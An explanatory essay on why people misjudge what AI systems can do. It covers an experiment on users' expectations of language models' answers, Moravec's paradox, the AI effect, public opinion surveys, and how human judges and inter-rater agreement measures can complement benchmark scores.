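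Participants' inferences about what a model could do were often wrong. Llama-2, a language model from Meta, calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It correctly answered a question about players swapping positions in a football team, then failed on an almost identical one. It correctly stated what Hume thought morality rests on, but failed to identify which of two people had done something clearly wrong. In each case, participants who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

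A more capable model can be worse to use if its users misjudge what it can do. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who understands A's limits gives it ten arithmetic questions and gets ten right answers. If the same user assumes that B can do all mathematics and gives it ten questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, a third of the answers will be wrong.

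To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched eight models' answers:

score = average of [y × b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] / average of [y + α(1 − y)]

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's estimated chance that it is right, and α says how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to reject a right one. A user for whom α is 1 should rely on the model when b is above 50%. If α is 99, b has to be above 99%. The table shows the scores of four of the models:

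| User relies on the model above | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 has the best score when mistakes matter little and the worst when they matter a great deal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence and perform worse where the stakes are high. This is believable because GPT-4 answered more of the first questions correctly, which made participants trust its later mistakes more, even though they didn't know which model they were judging.

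The evidence for the reversal is weak, however. When α is 99, the score is almost entirely the average of 1 − b over the questions the model got wrong, so the figures mean that people gave GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca's about 61%. That difference is tiny for a sample of 500 pairs, especially since the estimates came from BERT's predictions of what people would believe.

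The score also does not reflect that GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes. If one model gets 20 questions out of 100 wrong and another gets 60 wrong, people who accept wrong answers at the rates just given will accept about 12 from the better model and 37 from the worse one. It is safer to conclude that people had too much confidence in wrong answers from every model.

Other experiments found related errors. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. They also tended to overestimate its performance relative to their own. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), which looked at choices instead of factual answers, people expected the AI to choose as they would. The same paper summarises two studies from 2024 that used factual questions. In one, people who saw how someone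 did at one task predicted well how that person would do at another, but their predictions were poor when a language model took the person's place. In the other, Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect whatever is hard for people to be hard for a language model too.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well at draughts and intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He argued that perception and movement feel easy to us because our ancestors' brains evolved to do them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and we are still bad at it. Writers on AI now call this observation Moravec's paradox, and often state it as a general rule that what is easy for people is hard for machines.

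Chess and the slow progress of household robots support the rule, but image classification and Go don't fit it well. Any child can name the objects in a photograph, and very few adults can play Go as well as Lee Sedol, so the rule suggests that programs should have mastered photographs long after Go. But a classifier beat the trained annotator's 5.1% error on ImageNet in 2015, a year before AlphaGo beat Lee. In the rule's defense, telling 118 breeds of dog apart is not a child's skill, and trained people still did better than the best program of 2020 on photographs of objects.

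A larger problem is that people remember only the surprising examples. The rule concerns two of the four cells in this table:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Telling a black picture from a white one | Clearing a cluttered table |
| **Hard for people** | Multiplying ten-digit numbers | Predicting share prices |

People rarely mention the tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, or hard for both. If most tasks are of these two kinds, then how hard a task is for humans is a good guide to how hard it is for machines. To test this, researchers would have to draw up a broad list of tasks before looking at any results, measure how hard each is for humans and for machines, and calculate the correlation. Nobody appears to have done this on a wide enough sample to settle the question.

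The evidence is better for a weaker claim, that what people find hard can be a poor guide to what is hard for programs, even within one benchmark. In Shankar and colleagues' study, different photographs were hard for the human labellers and for the programs. This makes inferences like those in Vafa and colleagues' experiment unsafe, whether or not the difficulties are reversed in general.

### The AI effect

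People also often stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a program has it. This is known as the AI effect, or "moving the goalposts". In the Scientific American interview, Campbell gives the example of chess. People now say that of course computers are good at it, since it has clear rules and goals and hides no information, but the field needed about 50 years to beat the world champion.

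The effect especially distorts judgements of progress. If people drop every solved task from their idea of intelligence, the distance still to go always looks about the same. Hanson worded his question to experts so as to prevent this.

Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, defends people who think less of a test of intelligence after a computer passes it. Early researchers thought a computer would have to master thinking before it could play chess, because the only chess players they knew were people, who could think about other things as well. Then programmers built good chess programs with methods that had little to do with general intelligence. Nobody could have been sure beforehand that this was possible, so people who then lowered their opinion of chess as a test had learned something about chess.

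This argument is convincing for chess, because Deep Blue could beat Kasparov but do nothing else. The essay applies the same argument to GPT-4's high mark in a school biology exam, which it attributes to shallow reasoning combined with enormous knowledge. This is less convincing, because GPT-4 could do many other things, and its success shows that the exam needs little reasoning only if we already assume that GPT-4 reasons badly. Testing GPT-4 on new problems that knowledge alone can't solve would provide separate evidence of how well it reasons.

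Asking people in advance which result would change their minds is a fair way to tell whether they are later learning or making excuses. The essay partly meets this standard by saying that the tasks language models had mastered needed neither context nor a long process of trial and revision, so success at more of them would not mean much. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 don't fit that description, because a player has to explore an unfamiliar game and revise its ideas. The results count against the view that language models can do only short, self-contained tasks, though a puzzle game is still far from the open-ended creative work the essay refers to.

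The word "intelligent" leads to this kind of dispute. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), about 71% of the researchers surveyed did not consider current systems intelligent, but about 56% of the students among them did. In the paper's ranking of things by how many researchers called them intelligent, language models come below ants and above amoebas. The respondents surely didn't believe that an ant could do more benchmark tasks than a language model. Their answers mostly reflect what they mean by the word, so asking whether a system is intelligent can't replace asking what it can do.

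### What the public thinks AI can do

Surveys of the public more often cover hopes, fears and habits than what AI can do. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), for example, asked Americans about risks, benefits and trust in scientists. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, came closer to testing knowledge. It gave Americans a list of actions and asked whether AI could already do each one, would be able to in two to three years, four to nine years, or ten or more years, or would never be able to.

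The Institute had marked which actions AI could already do, so it could sort people by how much they knew. It found that many people recognise what AI can do, but fewer know about some of its negative aspects. But the marking depends on what "can" means. A system may do something once in a demonstration, nine times out of ten, or reliably enough to sell, so people who answered "not yet" may only have had a stricter meaning in mind.

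YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) reports how often 1,082 American adults thought they could tell AI's work from the real thing:

| | Always or usually | Sometimes | Rarely or never | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 35% | 30% | 21% | 14% |
| Photo | 31% | 31% | 23% | 15% |
| Voice | 31% | 26% | 25% | 18% |
| Text | 25% | 27% | 28% | 20% |
| Music | 22% | 24% | 31% | 23% |

YouGov didn't show the respondents any pictures or recordings, so these answers measure confidence rather than skill. Ordinary experience is a poor guide to how well someone spots fakes. People remember the fakes they spot, but nobody tells them about the ones they miss, so a person who catches one in ten could honestly believe they catch nearly all.

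People were more modest about competing with a chatbot. Only 16% thought they would pick stocks better than one, and 35% thought they would do worse. For predicting national elections, the figures were 21% and 25%, too close to tell apart given the survey's 3.9-point margin of error.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compares people's predictions about a chatbot's benefit with measurements, using 24 simple tasks such as naming an Olympic medallist. One group predicted how much time and effort each task would take with and without a chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned other people to work with or without one, and recorded their time and effort. People overestimated the chatbot's benefit. They may still have judged its ability correctly, since a chatbot can name a medallist perfectly and save no time if the user has to type the question. A survey with questions only about whether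 AI is "useful" or "good at" something would mix up ability and benefit.

The public's answers also depend on what people take "AI" to mean and on whether they have tried it. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29% of adults thought of chatbots first when they heard the term, and 8% thought of robots or science fiction. About half had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, but 51% didn't use chatbots, so many people's opinions of them must come from news reports and other people. A survey could deal with this by naming a particular system, describing a task exactly, and reporting users' and non-users' answers separately.

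### What an observer can add to a score

Despite these errors, people who watch a system closely can notice things that its score doesn't reflect. When Toby Manning played through AlphaGo's games against Fan, he was struck that its play never suddenly got worse. Other Go programs, he told Nature, would make a lot of sensible moves and then abruptly start playing badly. Two programs with the same rating could differ in this way, which matters to anyone who has to rely on one of them.

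Observers can also find out why a program loses. IBM hired grandmasters to play against Deep Blue and look for weaknesses. Afterwards, the grandmasters and engineers worked out what each weakness was and whether anyone could fix it. IBM could have learned from a rating how often Deep Blue lost, but not what to change.

Human judgement can sometimes show that a score measures quality poorly. Constantin found no clear progress in machine translation when she compared BLEU scores, which measure how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference version. But human judges rated Google's 2016 neural translations as 60–87% better than the earlier ones. She concluded that BLEU might not measure quality well. The judges were probably closer to the truth, since a good translation can use quite different words from the reference.

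Impressions are most useful when observers don't know what they are looking at. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to its owner's unintentional cues. A questioner who didn't know the answers could not have given them away. To test a new Go program, researchers could mix its games with those of people and programs with known ratings, remove the names, and ask professionals to estimate each player's strength. If the professionals rate the known programs too low because of their style, the researchers can measure that error and allow for it when interpreting the new program's rating.

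Judges should write down their predictions before they see the result, as the participants in Vafa and colleagues' experiment did. Otherwise they can easily decide afterwards that a win was unsurprising or that the task was never a good test. Each prediction should give a probability. It should also name the version of the program, because professionals' estimates of the October version of AlphaGo were of limited use in judging the March version.

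Several judges are better than one, provided that they report how far they agree. The raw share of agreement can mislead. Suppose two judges each say that a program played at professional level in 80 games out of 100. If they answered at random in these proportions, they would still agree on 68 games. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

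If the two judges agree on 76 games, kappa is 0.08/0.32, or 0.25. Their agreement exceeds chance by only a quarter of the possible margin, so their verdicts depend heavily on who is judging.

High agreement doesn't make the judges right, because they may all be making the same mistake. If each judge's estimate has a typical error of σ and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the average of n judges has a typical error of

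σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each judge's error has a standard deviation of 200 Elo points, averaging nine independent judges reduces it to 67. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging nine reduces it only to 149, and no number of judges can bring it below 141. The professionals who assessed AlphaGo had all studied the same few games, so asking more professionals would have helped very little, and Lee Sedol could have learned more from one person who had played the March version.
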